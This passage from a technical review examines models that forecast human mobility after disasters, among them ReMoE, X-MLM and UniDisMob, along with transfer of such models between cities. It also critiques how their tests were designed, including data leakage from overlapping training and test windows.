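A model with a memory can retrieve only situations like those in its training data. Training on pooled records from many past disasters gives a model examples of disrupted movement before the next disaster begins. These examples are useful if the new disaster has something in common with the old ones, such as the way early damage relates to later recovery.

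Song, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built an early pooled model in *A Simulator of Human Emergency Mobility Following Disasters*, using three years of GPS records for 1.6 million people, four years of data on 17,520 earthquakes in Japan, news reports and transport network data. The model generates movements people might make after a disaster. The researchers concluded from their validation that these movements may be much more predictable than previously thought, which agrees with the findings from Haiti.

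The evidence is weaker than the number of earthquakes suggests. There were about 12 a day, so most must have been too weak to disrupt anyone's movements. They also all occurred in one country, and success there is weak evidence that a method would work for floods or hurricanes elsewhere.

### How much each past disaster adds

The number of disasters in the training data can matter more than the number of people or places. Suppose travel falls to a different average level in each disaster, and these levels have variance τ². A model predicts the level in a new disaster by averaging the levels in K past ones. Its expected squared error is

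τ² + τ²/K

The first term comes from the new disaster's departure from the average, and the second from having only K disasters to estimate that average. Going from one past disaster to six cuts the typical error by 24 per cent, but going from six to 11 cuts it by only another 3 per cent. More phones or road detectors would measure each past level more precisely but would not reduce either term. To reduce the first term, the model needs inputs that explain why disasters differ, or early data from the new one.

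*Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* found a similar levelling-off in accuracy in Florida. The researchers first trained their model on Hurricane Helene alone and tested it on Hurricane Milton. They then added earlier hurricanes to the training data one at a time, going back to 2016. Accuracy generally improved, but changed little after the first five or six storms. Because the oldest storms were always added last, their age may also explain why they helped little.

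Pooling also requires a common way to represent events recorded by different equipment. The Florida study starts with a map of 2,412 detectors and rebuilds the network every hour from those that are working. If a detector between two others fails, the model links its neighbours directly and adds the two distances. This reduced the RMSE for Milton by 8.4 per cent compared with a fixed network.

Across the whole network, the model's R² fell from 0.96 for forecasts one hour ahead to 0.83 for those six hours ahead. On Interstate 75, a major evacuation route, the six-hour R² was only 0.74. The longer forecasts matter most because they give agencies time to act.

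Two hurricanes in quick succession can produce very different responses. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health describes research in which movement out of the region rose by 29 per cent before Milton but by only 5 per cent before Helene, despite evacuation orders. The researchers suggest that people in wealthier, more densely populated coastal areas had better access to transport and information than people in poorer inland areas. A model given only the type of disaster would miss this difference. The Florida traffic model also uses recent traffic and the number of people under evacuation orders.

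In *Modeling Dynamics of Community Resilience to Extreme Events with Explainable Deep Learning*, Hao and Wang (2023) included more information about places. They combined a graph network with an LSTM to model movement in 666 census tracts across 14 medium-sized US cities hit by hurricanes. Their inputs covered changing hazard conditions and lasting features of each tract, such as walkability and social vulnerability. The model generally predicted smaller disruptions for walkable tracts and those with more green space under the same hazard conditions.

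The model still lost accuracy on hurricanes outside its training data, and lost more in new cities. Published figures for the loss conflict, but in all of them it is at least a third for new hurricanes and at least half for new cities. The sample of 666 tracts is large but contains only 14 examples of how a whole city responds.

There is even less evidence that a model developed on a single disaster will work in new ones. In *Situational-aware multi-graph convolutional recurrent network (SA-MGCRN) for travel demand forecasting during wildfires*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested their model on the 2019 Kincade Fire in California and concluded that emergency managers could use it directly in future wildfires. Their method updates the model regularly as a fire develops, which could correct for some patterns specific to Kincade, but a test on one fire cannot show how well this would work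 in another.

### How ReMoE makes a forecast

Lyu and Zhang's team designed ReMoE for disasters outside its training data. The study covers 18 US disasters (eight hurricanes, four winter storms, four wildfires and two floods), which affected 5,031 census tracts. ReMoE is a mixture of experts, a model made up of several small networks (the experts) and a router that sets each one's weight.

ReMoE makes each forecast in five steps:

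1. It calculates 16 features for the tract. Five describe the impact, such as how far movement fell and how quickly. Six describe early recovery and the tract's variability before the event. The other five describe its circumstances, including social vulnerability, population density and the hazard so far.
2. The router converts these features into a probability for each of five experts. It keeps the two highest and rescales them to add up to 1.
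3. Each expert splits the tract's recent mobility into a three-day average and the remaining fluctuations. It uses both to produce a seven-day recovery curve.
4. The model averages the two chosen experts' curves, using the router's weights.
5. A recurrent network adjusts the result for each day, using a forecast of the hazard.

For example, suppose the router gives two experts probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, and gives the other three lower probabilities. After rescaling, the two weights are 0.625 and 0.375. If these experts predict 90 and 70 per cent of normal mobility for a given day, the combined forecast is 82.5 per cent. A hazard correction of −3 percentage points lowers it to 79.5 per cent.

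Training also penalises the model if it relies too heavily on some experts or if their average curves have similar shapes. Without the first penalty, the router might send almost every tract to the same expert. Lyu and colleagues also weight the tracts so that every disaster counts equally. Otherwise, larger disasters would dominate training, because the number of affected tracts ranges from 24 for Hurricane Dorian to 786 for Winter Storm Uri.

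### Tests at increasing distance from the training data

The team ran three kinds of test. For familiar disasters, it divided the tracts at random, so each disaster contributed tracts to both training and testing. For held-out events, it trained the model on 14 disasters and tested it on the other four, one of each type. It did this eight times with different combinations. For held-out hazards, it removed every disaster of one type from training and tested the model on that type.

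The table gives the RMSE as a fraction of normal mobility, so 0.055 means a typical error of 5.5 percentage points. TCN is a convolutional network that detects patterns over time, and DUET is a forecasting network that groups similar patterns. ARIMAX is a classical statistical method.

| Model | Familiar disasters | Held-out events | Held-out hazards | Increase from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
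| ReMoE | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 51% |
| iTransformer | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.102 | 79% |
| TCN | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.097 | 67% |
| DUET | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.091 | 54% |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.095 | 40% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.102 | 48% |
| ARIMAX | 0.099 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 29% |

iTransformer, a transformer that applies attention across input series, had the lowest RMSE of ReMoE's 12 rivals on familiar disasters. It came sixth on held-out events and joint seventh on held-out hazards. One likely reason is that the familiar test rewards knowledge of a particular disaster. If most tracts hit by a flood stayed at 70 per cent of normal mobility for two weeks, a model can learn this from some of them and apply it to the rest. That knowledge is of little use in the next flood.

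The standard mixture of experts rose from ninth among the rivals to joint second on held-out hazards. Chronos-2, the pretrained time-series model, came tenth on familiar disasters, joint third on held-out events and joint seventh on held-out hazards. Its broad training seems to have made it less dependent on having seen the particular disaster, but it was not among the best models for a new type of hazard. ARIMAX had the smallest percentage increase in error but the highest error in every test.

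ReMoE's lead over iTransformer grew from 0.002 on familiar disasters to 0.019 on held-out hazards. Its lead over DUET, the strongest rival on held-out hazards, grew only from 0.004 to 0.008. ReMoE's mean absolute error on held-out hazards was 0.069, against 0.071 for DUET, so most of ReMoE's advantage came from avoiding large errors. It also better predicted when in the week the missing movement would occur, with an average timing error of 1.08 days against 1.28 for DUET.

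The comparison between familiar and held-out disasters isn't exact, because the mix of hazards also changes. The two floods make up a ninth of the events in the familiar test but a quarter of those in each held-out-event test. If floods are harder to predict than hurricanes, the larger share of floods alone would raise the average error in the held-out-event tests. Each test uses the same mix for every model, so the models' rankings are more informative than the size of the increase in error.

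For floods, the two held-out tests also differ by only one flood in the training data, because holding out one flood leaves one and holding out both leaves none. The wildfire evidence comes from only 185 tracts in four fires. An average over the four hazards could therefore look good even if the model did badly on one of them.

### The contribution of each part

Lyu and colleagues also tested versions of ReMoE with one part removed or replaced.

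| Version | Familiar disasters | Held-out events | Held-out hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Learned summary instead of the 11 mobility features | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.093 |
| One network instead of five experts | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| No hazard correction | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.094 |

Using five expert networks instead of one lowered the error by 0.006 on familiar disasters, 0.010 on held-out events and 0.018 on held-out hazards. The mobility features the researchers chose also helped most on held-out hazards. A network that learns its own summary may pick up details specific to the training disasters, whereas the size of a drop in movement means the same thing in a wildfire as in a flood.

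The hazard correction lowered the error in the same three tests by 0.009, 0.006 and 0.011, so its benefit did not grow steadily as the tests moved further from the training data. Without the correction, ReMoE would have been no better than DUET on held-out events and slightly worse on held-out hazards.

To see why the correction is harder to transfer, it helps to know what its input represents. ReMoE first calculates the pressure P on a tract by adding up the hazard's intensity there and in neighbouring tracts, then reducing the total as time passes. It converts this into a score between 0 and 1:

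score = P/(1 + P)

The formula for P comes from an earlier model of movement in crises, which Li, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Physics-informed Neural ODE for Post-disaster Mobility Recovery*, also use. In that model,

mobility = normal mobility/(1 + P)

The score therefore equals the fall in mobility that the earlier model would predict, as a share of normal mobility. If P is 0.25, mobility is 80 per cent of normal and the score is 0.2. ReMoE does not treat this relation as exact, and its recurrent network is trained on past disasters to adjust the forecast.

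Hazard intensity measures rainfall in hurricanes, temperature drop in winter storms, streamflow in floods and near-ground smoke in wildfires, so the same score can correspond to different changes in movement. People may drive to work through thin smoke but be unable to cross a flooded street. When all wildfires are missing from training, the network has to apply what it learned from rain, cold and rivers to smoke. Lyu and colleagues likewise suggest that the relation between hazard pressure and mobility varies too much between disasters for the correction to be stable, a form of concept shift in one part of the model.

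Errors in the hazard forecast are a separate problem. On familiar disasters, ReMoE did better with forecast hazard conditions than with none, and almost as well as with the conditions that actually occurred. The gap between using forecast and actual conditions widened for later days, probably because weather forecasts become less reliable. Better weather forecasts would close this gap, but they would not provide information about how people respond to smoke.

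### Recurring types of recovery

ReMoE's design assumes that recovery takes a limited number of forms, which occur in different disasters and combine in different ways. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hsu and Mostafavi, which identified three typical forms in more than 2,000 curves of disruption and recovery. They also grouped the curves in their own data, covering 22 days for each tract, and found four types:

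- Movement falls slightly and soon returns to normal.
- Movement falls sharply and stays low.
- Movement rebounds quickly at first, then recovers more slowly.
- Movement falls severely and recovers slowly and steadily.

The researchers compared the curves using dynamic time warping, which let two similar recoveries match even if one ran up to two days behind the other. The four types did not depend on any single disaster. When the researchers repeated the grouping 18 times, leaving out a different disaster each time, the new groups agreed well with the originals, averaging 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

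The boundaries between the types are less clear. The silhouette score measures how much closer each curve is to its own group than to the nearest other group, with 1 for complete separation and 0 for curves on the boundary. Using four groups gave a score of 0.34, the highest for any number of groups from two to eight, but this still indicates considerable overlap. The team also chose the number of groups partly by requiring each group to include several disasters, so the method partly explains why every type recurs.

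ReMoE's experts correspond roughly to these types. The router gave one expert 53.7 per cent of the weight for tracts with a mild, brief disruption, and another expert 51.2 per cent for tracts with a severe disruption and slow recovery, compared with 20 per cent each under equal weighting. However, the router's features come largely from the first 15 of the 22 days that define the types, so some correspondence would appear even if the experts had learned nothing about the following week.

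The recovery types suggest that past recoveries can help predict new ones, and the held-out tests support this more directly. The types do not explain why a tract recovers as it does, and an agency cannot infer a tract's type from the kind of disaster. Hurricanes, for example, can disrupt some tracts briefly and others for a long time. The type is also not always clear by the fifth day, because a quick rebound could continue until movement is normal or slow down halfway, and the difference matters for deciding where to send help.

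Dividing movement by its normal level also makes disasters look more alike, because it leaves out how many people are involved. Both sets of types come only from weather hazards and, in Lyu and colleagues' data, wildfires, so they provide no evidence about earthquakes.

### Forecasting after the fifth day

ReMoE needs five days of data from after the event, so it can predict recovery but not the onset of a disaster. For the Lahaina fire in Hawaii, which began on 8 August 2023, it would need data through 13 August to forecast movement from 14 to 20 August, by which time people had fled. In more than 95 per cent of the cases Lyu and colleagues studied, movement had started to recover by the time the forecast began.

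Stopping the observations on the third day made the forecasts less accurate, while continuing past the fifth day improved them little. Extending the forecast from seven days to 14 made it much less accurate. The early signs of recovery were the most useful group of router features. Removing them raised the error on familiar disasters from 0.055 to 0.064, a larger increase than from removing either the impact features or those describing the tract's circumstances. These signs are not yet available to an agency that needs a forecast on the first day.

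Because so much of the curve is already known, a simple forecast might also do well. It could assume that movement stays at its latest level, or continue the recent trend until movement returns to normal. The 12 models compared with ReMoE include neither forecast. Testing both against ReMoE would show how much the experts and the other 17 disasters improve on a prediction made from the first five days alone.

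The choice of disasters probably makes the task easier too. Lyu and colleagues selected events with a clear timeline in official records, enough phone data, and as little interference as possible from other disasters. They also excluded tracts that normally have fewer than 50 movements a day, which may leave out some remote communities. They call for tests on more disasters, including ones that overlap.

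Two of the hurricanes, Helene and Milton, come close to overlapping. The normal level of movement for Milton is calculated from 16 to 29 September 2024, which includes Helene on 27 September. If Helene reduced movement in any of the tracts that Milton later hit, the normal level for those tracts would be too low, and their recovery from Milton would look more complete than it was. ReMoE's forecast week for Helene, 3 to 9 October, also includes the days before Milton, when people in parts of Florida were evacuating again.

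## Transfer between cities

Data from a city that has had a severe flood may help predict movement in a city that never has, but places in one city aren't already matched to places in another. A next-location model has a separate output for each place on its list. If a model trained in Guilin predicts that people go to place 412 in heavy rain, that prediction is no use in Zhongshan, where place 412 could be a different kind of place. Graph networks have the same problem when some of their weights belong to particular detectors or junctions. ReMoE avoids it by forecasting each tract's movement as a share of its normal level, but it doesn't predict where people go.

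Researchers have tried matching similar areas, transferring the purposes of trips instead of their destinations, and training one model on several cities that share some of its weights.

### Matching areas

*CityCoupling* (Fan, Song et al., 2016) links Tokyo to Osaka to simulate how people in Osaka would move if an earthquake disrupted their city as the 2011 Tohoku earthquake disrupted Tokyo. As a simplified example, suppose a Tokyo district that normally holds 10,000 people at six in the evening held 16,000 after the earthquake because the trains had stopped. If the matching district in Osaka normally holds 5,000 at that hour, its projected population is 8,000.

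Researchers can test the matching with records from ordinary days, which both cities have, but they can't test the projected earthquake movements this way because Osaka did not go through the same disruption. An event that affected both cities, such as a typhoon, would allow a partial test.

*Mobsimilarity* (2021) compares patterns of movement on ordinary days within squares of five by five kilometres, using a month of GPS records from 1,000 people. The researchers took the busiest square in Tokyo, around Shinjuku, and searched 121 overlapping squares in Osaka for the most similar one. The best match, turned upside down, contained Osaka's most popular business area, and two standard measures of fit selected the same square. The researchers considered the result reasonable, but it is only one example, and pairing the busiest areas of the two cities might have given much the same answer.

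Even a perfect match between areas on ordinary days may fail in a disaster. Two business districts can fill and empty at the same hours although one is on a hill and the other is beside a river, but a flood would empty only the second. Area matching therefore needs information about the hazard as well as about movement.

*Intercity Simulation of Human Mobility at Rare Events via Reinforcement Learning* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and Sekimoto, 2020) uses simulated people who learn from rare events in other cities. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The paper's method transfers rules of behaviour, so it depends less on matching each district to the right counterpart.

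### Transferring places directly

CHAML, a 2021 method, was designed to recommend places to people in cities with little data. It uses meta-learning, in which a model is trained to adapt to one city after another so that it can later adapt to a new one from few examples. Tang and colleagues trained it on movements during extreme rain in six Chinese cities and tested it in a seventh, Zhongshan. Its accuracy was still 38.9 per cent lower in extreme rain than in normal conditions, and its mean reciprocal rank was 31.4 per cent lower.

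These losses are smaller than DeepMove's, but CHAML was hardly more accurate in the rain. Its top prediction was correct 13.8 per cent of the time, against 13.5 per cent for DeepMove, which had trained only on normal days in Zhongshan. CATUS, another cross-city method, reached 17.8 per cent, but STiSAN+, which like DeepMove had trained only on normal local data, reached 18.7 per cent. Transferring disaster data from other cities in this way therefore had no clear advantage over training on normal local data.

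The published mean reciprocal ranks of CHAML and CATUS in the rain are lower than their Acc@1 scores, which is impossible. Flashback's normal scores have the same problem. The exact size of CHAML's loss is therefore uncertain.

### Transferring intentions with X-MLM

Tang and colleagues' own method, X-MLM (first called DisasterMobLLM), predicts what kind of trip a person will make next, and a model trained in the target city then predicts the place. A trip from a residential area to a shopping street can count as the same kind of trip in Guilin and Zhongshan. The researchers call these kinds of trip "intentions", although they infer them from surroundings rather than by asking people why they travelled.

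X-MLM makes a prediction in five steps:

1. It describes each trip by the types of places at both ends, the distance to the nearest transport facility and the kinds of road in between. It aligns these descriptions across cities using transfer component analysis, then groups similar trips into clusters. Each cluster is an intention, and staying put is a separate one.
2. A transformer trained on normal days in all seven cities predicts the person's next intention. It expresses the answer in the numerical form that a language model uses for words.
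3. A search finds the recorded trajectories with the most similar sequences of intentions, using dynamic time warping. Some come from extreme events in the other cities and some from the target city under different conditions.
4. A language model, Llama-3-8B, receives the person's past intentions, the predicted next one, the similar sequences and the severity of the event. It decides whether the prediction is right. If not, it decides whether the person will stay put and, if they won't, which other intention is more likely.
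5. An existing model such as STiSAN+, trained on normal days in the target city, combines the revised intention with the person's movements to predict a specific place.

Suppose someone in Zhongshan usually goes from work to a restaurant on Fridays, so the transformer predicts a restaurant trip. In the retrieved sequences from Guilin and Qingyuan, people with similar routines stayed where they were during heavy rain, so the language model changes the predicted intention to staying put. STiSAN+ should then give more weight to the person's current location.

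Tang and colleagues trained the language model on the extreme days in the six source cities to teach it how rain changes intentions. They left most of its weights unchanged and trained a short series of numbers that is placed before each input. Part of this series represents the event's severity.

### Results in Zhongshan

The table compares X-MLM with some competing models during extreme rain. F1 for staying put combines the share of predicted stays that were real with the share of real stays that the model predicted.

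| Model | Movement data used for training | Acc@1 | Acc@10 | F1 for staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAML | Extreme rain in other cities | 0.138 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| STiSAN+ | Normal days in Zhongshan | 0.187 | 0.320 | 0.375 |
| ST-MoE-BERT | Normal days in Zhongshan | 0.212 | 0.419 | 0.334 |
| DeepMob | Part of the rainy period in Zhongshan | 0.218 | 0.429 | 0.370 |
| X-MLM with STiSAN+ | Normal days in all cities, extreme rain in the other six | 0.290 | 0.512 | 0.506 |

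X-MLM's Acc@1 was 32.8 per cent higher than that of DeepMob, the best competing model on this measure, although DeepMob was trained on data from the same rainy period in the same city. X-MLM's F1 for staying put was 35.0 per cent higher than that of STiSAN+. With each of three underlying models (DeepMove, Flashback and STiSAN+), X-MLM restored Acc@1 in the rain to within about 1.5 per cent of that model's normal score.

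The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using intentions, because X-MLM also had more varied data than the other models. CHAML had no normal data from Zhongshan, and STiSAN+ had no disaster data. X-MLM may also have used some disaster data from Zhongshan itself. The search in step 3 can retrieve trajectories from the target city during extreme events of a different severity, and Tang and colleagues don't report whether it used other rainy days there.

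They also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Acc@10 | MRR | F1 for staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full X-MLM | 0.512 | 0.321 | 0.506 |
| No similar trajectories | 0.315 | 0.269 | 0.325 |
| No learned representation of severity | 0.339 | 0.277 | 0.340 |
| No special treatment of staying put | 0.290 | 0.223 | 0.239 |
| No language model | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.258 |
| STiSAN+ alone | 0.320 | 0.219 | 0.375 |

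Removing any one part eliminated most or all of the improvement in Acc@10 over STiSAN+. Removing the learned representation of severity had the smallest effect, but still eliminated 90 per cent of the improvement. All four reduced versions were also worse than STiSAN+ alone at predicting who would stay put. If the parts contributed independently, they could not each account for nearly the whole improvement. They may depend heavily on one another, or the researchers may have tuned the reduced versions less carefully. In both cases, the table is a poor guide to how much each part contributes.

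In extreme rain, the language model's revisions raised the share of correctly predicted intentions from 44 to 76 per cent, above the transformer's 69 per cent on normal days. The F1 score for staying put rose from 0.422 to 0.745.

Much of that improvement was lost when the method chose a place. Staying means remaining at the current location, so repeating that location whenever the revised intention was to stay should have kept the F1 at about 0.745. The final predictions scored only 0.506. The last step combines the intention with a model trained on normal days, which may still favour the places people usually go next.

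The test also covers a narrow range of conditions. All seven cities are in two neighbouring provinces of southern China, and all the events were rainstorms. The heaviest rain in Zhongshan was about 90 millimetres, while the maximum in the other six cities ranged from 75 to 127, so X-MLM had examples of both lighter and heavier rain to learn from. Tang and colleagues found that intentions differed less between cities than between normal and extreme conditions. This supports their approach, but they illustrated the finding with two adjacent cities, Zhongshan and Zhuhai.

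The instructions to the language model include the rule that people are more likely to stay still in a severe event. This is sensible for rain but would be wrong for a wildfire with an evacuation order. Tang and colleagues suggest testing wildfires and evacuations in future work.

Speed could also limit the method's use in an emergency. X-MLM took 5.67 seconds on two high-end graphics processors. If this is the time needed to predict one person's next location, predictions for 100,000 people would take more than six days on the same equipment.

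### Sharing parameters across cities

*A Unified Model for Human Mobility Generation in Natural Disasters* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniDisMob, a diffusion model that generates realistic trajectories for a population rather than predicting where a given person will go. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible trajectory remains.

The parameters, or weights, are of two kinds. Shared parameters are for patterns that recur across cities, while each city has private parameters for its own layout and habits. Training repeats the following cycle for each source city:

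1. Copy the current shared parameters and add the city's private ones.
2. Adjust both on part of the city's data.
3. Test the result on the rest of the data and use the errors to update the common version of the shared parameters.

The third step favours shared parameters that work well after a small amount of local training. In a new city, the model starts with these shared parameters and learns private ones from local trajectories on normal days.

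UniDisMob represents the disaster with the same formula as ReMoE, in which mobility equals its normal level divided by 1 + P, where P is the pressure from the hazard. The model receives the resulting share of normal mobility as an input, and training penalises differences between the total flows it generates and those the formula predicts.

Since P cannot be negative, the formula never predicts more movement than normal. It can describe people staying at home, but not a crowd arriving at a shelter or a road filling with evacuees. The rest of the model can learn such increases from the data, but the penalty biases its predictions against them.

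Long and colleagues trained UniDisMob on a hurricane in Houston, a rainstorm in Guilin, extreme heat in Phoenix and a winter storm in Boston. They then tested it on a wildfire in Los Angeles, a winter storm in Worcester and extreme heat in Sacramento. The model used a small number of trajectories from normal days in each test city, but none from the three disasters. Only the Los Angeles test involved a new type of hazard, since training had already covered winter storms and extreme heat. Worcester is also in the same state as Boston.

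UniDisMob had the best score on every measure in all three cities, with an average improvement of more than 8 per cent. Four of the six measures compare the real and generated distributions of distance travelled, radius of gyration, time spent at each place and number of places visited per day. These distributions can match even when the generated destinations are wrong. For example, if real evacuees drove 30 kilometres north and generated ones drove 30 kilometres south, their distances would be identical.

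The other two measures are how far mobility fell and how quickly it recovered. UniDisMob has an advantage on both because its training penalises departures from the formula for this fall and recovery, and the recovery measure is a parameter of that formula. In the four training cities, UniDisMob's average percentage error for the fall in mobility was between 7.4 and 8.3, compared with 8.8 to 10.4 for the best rival, COLA, which also transfers knowledge between cities.

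Removing the meta-learning raised this error by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, while removing the penalty based on the formula raised it by 1.0 to 1.5. The formula therefore seems to matter more than the division into shared and private parameters. But the published comparisons cover only the four cities used for training, and shared parameters should help most in a new city.

### Rescaling in normal times

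Transfer between cities is easier to study when there is no disaster, because there is enough local data to check the result. Yang and Schläpfer (2026), in *Street-level mobility interactions transfer across cities with minimal local data*, trained a model on Los Angeles and tested it in San Francisco and Fresno. They used 1.1 billion GPS records from March 2023 to predict how many people would move from one place to another in the next hour, such as from a bus stop to a school.

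Their model describes each place by its type, its relative position in the city, the number of people there and the weather. It predicts the flow between two places from their descriptions, using the same weights for every pair. It therefore works for any number of places and doesn't need a list matching places in one city to places in the other.

The table gives the mean absolute error in San Francisco, in people per hour. Adapted models start from the Los Angeles model, and the others use only San Francisco data.

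| Model and local training data | All flows | Busiest 1% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles model, no local training | 0.227 | 2.008 |
| Adapted, one day | 0.391 | 1.519 |
| From scratch, one day | 0.647 | 2.074 |
| Adapted, nine days | 0.218 | 1.450 |
| From scratch, nine days | 0.283 | 1.510 |
| From scratch, full month | 0.291 | 1.415 |

Across all flows, the unchanged Los Angeles model predicted better than a model trained on a month of San Francisco data. But on the busiest flows, which matter most for crowding, it did little better than a model trained from scratch on one day of data. Adapting it with one day of data cut the error on those flows by a quarter but raised the overall error by 72 per cent.

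The overall error is a weak test of what a model has learned because most flows consist of one person. Yang and Schläpfer gave busy flows extra weight in training. When they removed this weighting in Los Angeles, the overall error fell by three quarters, while the error on the busiest flows rose by more than 60 per cent. A model can get a good overall score by predicting very small flows almost everywhere. The study doesn't compare the Los Angeles model with a forecast of one person for every pair, which would show how much the model improves on that simple guess.

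In Fresno, adaptation didn't consistently improve predictions of the busiest flows. With three days of data, a model trained from scratch had a mean absolute error of 0.802 on these flows, compared with 0.858 for the adapted model. But the model trained from scratch had an overall error of 1.480, about three times that of the adapted model.

Yang and Schläpfer explain the transfer mainly as rescaling. Flows decrease with distance in a similar way in Los Angeles and San Francisco, but their size differs. For example, if flows between typical places one and ten kilometres apart average 3 and 1.5 people in the first city, and 2 and 1 in the second, an adapted model only has to multiply by two thirds, while a new model would have to learn the effect of distance from scratch. The relation between the number of people at a place and the number leaving it also transferred well.

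Some flows needed more than rescaling. Adaptation barely changed the model's typical error for about half the pairs of place types, but it had to adjust the predictions for the rest. For example, movement between a bus stop and a school followed a different daily pattern in the two cities.

A disaster is less likely to change all flows by the same factor. If trips to offices fall by 80 per cent and trips to hospitals double, the model would need a separate correction for each kind of trip, which a day of normal data would not supply. The weather effects that transferred came from ordinary spring weather in California, so they are also a poor guide to extreme weather.

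The study made the task easier in two other ways. It tested only pairs of places between which someone moved during the hour, so the model never had to predict which connections would be active. That may be the main question after an earthquake. The model also received hourly counts of people at each place, taken from the local GPS data. "Without any local data" therefore means that the model was not trained on local flows, and a city with no phone records would need another source for the counts.

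### Language models as a source of knowledge about cities

Gao and Wu describe a language model's knowledge of everyday activities and places as a useful prior, a starting assumption to combine with data. Words such as "school" and "restaurant" keep their meaning from one city to the next, so this knowledge can be used in a new city without matching its places to those in another. But it may not describe how people in a particular city move.

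*Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict residents' mobility from facts about their area, such as income, age, racial composition, density and access to public transport. The study used 2021 phone data from about 977,000 devices in 8,756 small census areas across Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The models classified mobility in each area as low, medium or high compared with the rest of the metropolitan area. They did this for eight measures, including distance travelled and the variety of places visited, without being given any solved examples.

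Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best language models averaged 43.5 per cent accuracy, and the best conventional models trained on local data averaged 58.0 per cent. The language models' improvement over guessing was thus about 40 per cent as large as the conventional models'. The language models were best at predicting how widely people range, with about 50 per cent accuracy, and barely better than chance at predicting the variety of their trips.

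Abrar and colleagues also asked which way each fact should push the prediction, and compared the answers with regressions on the phone data. They examined Gemma-3-27B, the best language model overall, which tended to give each fact the same direction across different measures and cities. For example, it associated a larger Asian population with greater mobility in all 25 cases where its answers showed a clear trend, but the relation in the data was negative in 27 of 28 cases. It consistently associated a larger Black population with lower mobility.

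We can expect some disagreement because the regressions hold other characteristics constant, while a language model's response to each fact may partly reflect what usually accompanies it. The repeated directions are still a concern for transfer, since predictions that agree across cities may reflect the same built-in assumption. In an evacuation, a model with a built-in assumption that some groups travel less could underestimate how many people will leave their neighbourhoods.

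The audit used no disaster data, and newer language models may do better. Unlike the audited models, X-MLM trains on real movements in six cities, which could correct mistaken assumptions. A language model alone did not help in Zhongshan, where LLM4POI, trained on normal local movements and given the severity of the rain, had an Acc@1 of only 0.119, below STiSAN+ and DeepMove. To measure how much X-MLM gains from its language model's prior knowledge, Tang and colleagues would need to compare it with a network of the same size trained on the same movements but never on text.

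## How the design of a test affects the result

A missing comparison can make a transfer method look better than it is, and so can the way researchers divide their records into training and test cases. The risk is greatest when all the cases come from one disaster.

### Overlapping windows

The Florida traffic models use six hours of readings to forecast the next six, so each case is a 12-hour window. Windows that start one hour apart share 11 of their 12 hours. If a researcher draws 80 per cent of the windows at random for training, the chance that a test window has at least one of these neighbours in the training set is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 96 per cent.

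The windows overlap in their outcomes as well as their inputs. Each hour of traffic is an outcome in six windows, so when one is in the test set, the chance that none of the other five is in the training set is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. A model can therefore score well by memorizing the traffic in particular hours, which does not help it predict traffic in the next hurricane.

The Hurricane Ian study, *Network Wide Evacuation Traffic Prediction in a Rapidly Intensifying Hurricane*, states that it randomly shuffled its windows between training, validation and testing in each of ten runs. The researchers did this because they had no Facebook data between 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., and they argue that shuffling makes the model more robust to such gaps. They don't give the number of windows, but if each one had to fit within a day's 16 usable hours, there were five a day and ten in all. The test set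 would then be a single window, and at least three of the four other windows from that day would be in training, each overlapping the test window by at least eight hours. The high scores after transfer are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict traffic in any other evacuation.

For Hurricane Irma, Rahman and Hasan used 80 per cent of their 120 evacuation samples for training and 10 per cent for testing, but they don't say whether they split the samples at random or in time order. They describe ten random splits only for normal traffic. A random split of the evacuation data would have the same problem as the split in the Ian study. If they split the data in time order, the 12 test samples would together cover only 23 consecutive hours of one evacuation.

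The random splits probably also made the Irma model's error in normal traffic look too low, which exaggerates how much accuracy it lost in the evacuation. If the evacuation windows were shuffled too, the improvement from transfer is also exaggerated, because the unchanged model was not trained on any evacuation hours and so could not benefit from the shuffling.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how overlap between training and test windows affects the measured error of an LSTM that forecasts daily temperature. Making the windows before dividing the data, rather than after, lowered the apparent RMSE by up to 20.5 per cent in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves as the test set in turn. With a single division into earlier and later data, the effect was usually below 5 per cent. Their folds were unbroken blocks of time,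 so windows overlapped only near the edges. Shuffling the windows before dividing them would create overlap almost everywhere.

Random splits can also favour the wrong model. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to locate a smartphone in a mine from distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. Random splits overstated performance by 0.14 relative to tests on new phones and by 0.41 relative to tests on new people. The type of input that did best in the random split was not reliably the best in the harder tests. Platte and colleagues still report the random-split result, but label it an upper bound.

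The remedy is to divide the data before making any windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of machine faults, first cuts each series into separate blocks, so that no window spans two of them. A two-day evacuation is too short to split into many blocks, so it is better to hold out a whole hurricane, as the later Florida studies did with Milton.

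### Repeated trips

Models that predict where a person will go next have a similar problem. Kulkarni and Garbinato (2019), in *20 Years of Mobility Modeling & Prediction*, reviewed 1,680 papers and concluded that random splits are invalid for movement data because they let a model train on data recorded after the data it is tested on. The proportions of the split also mattered. On GPS records from Beijing, a simple recurrent network had an accuracy of 0.83 when trained on 80 per cent of the data and 0.65 when trained on 70 per cent. Kulkarni and Garbinato recommend a rolling test, which trains on the first tenth of the data and tests on the second, then trains on both and tests on the third, and so on.

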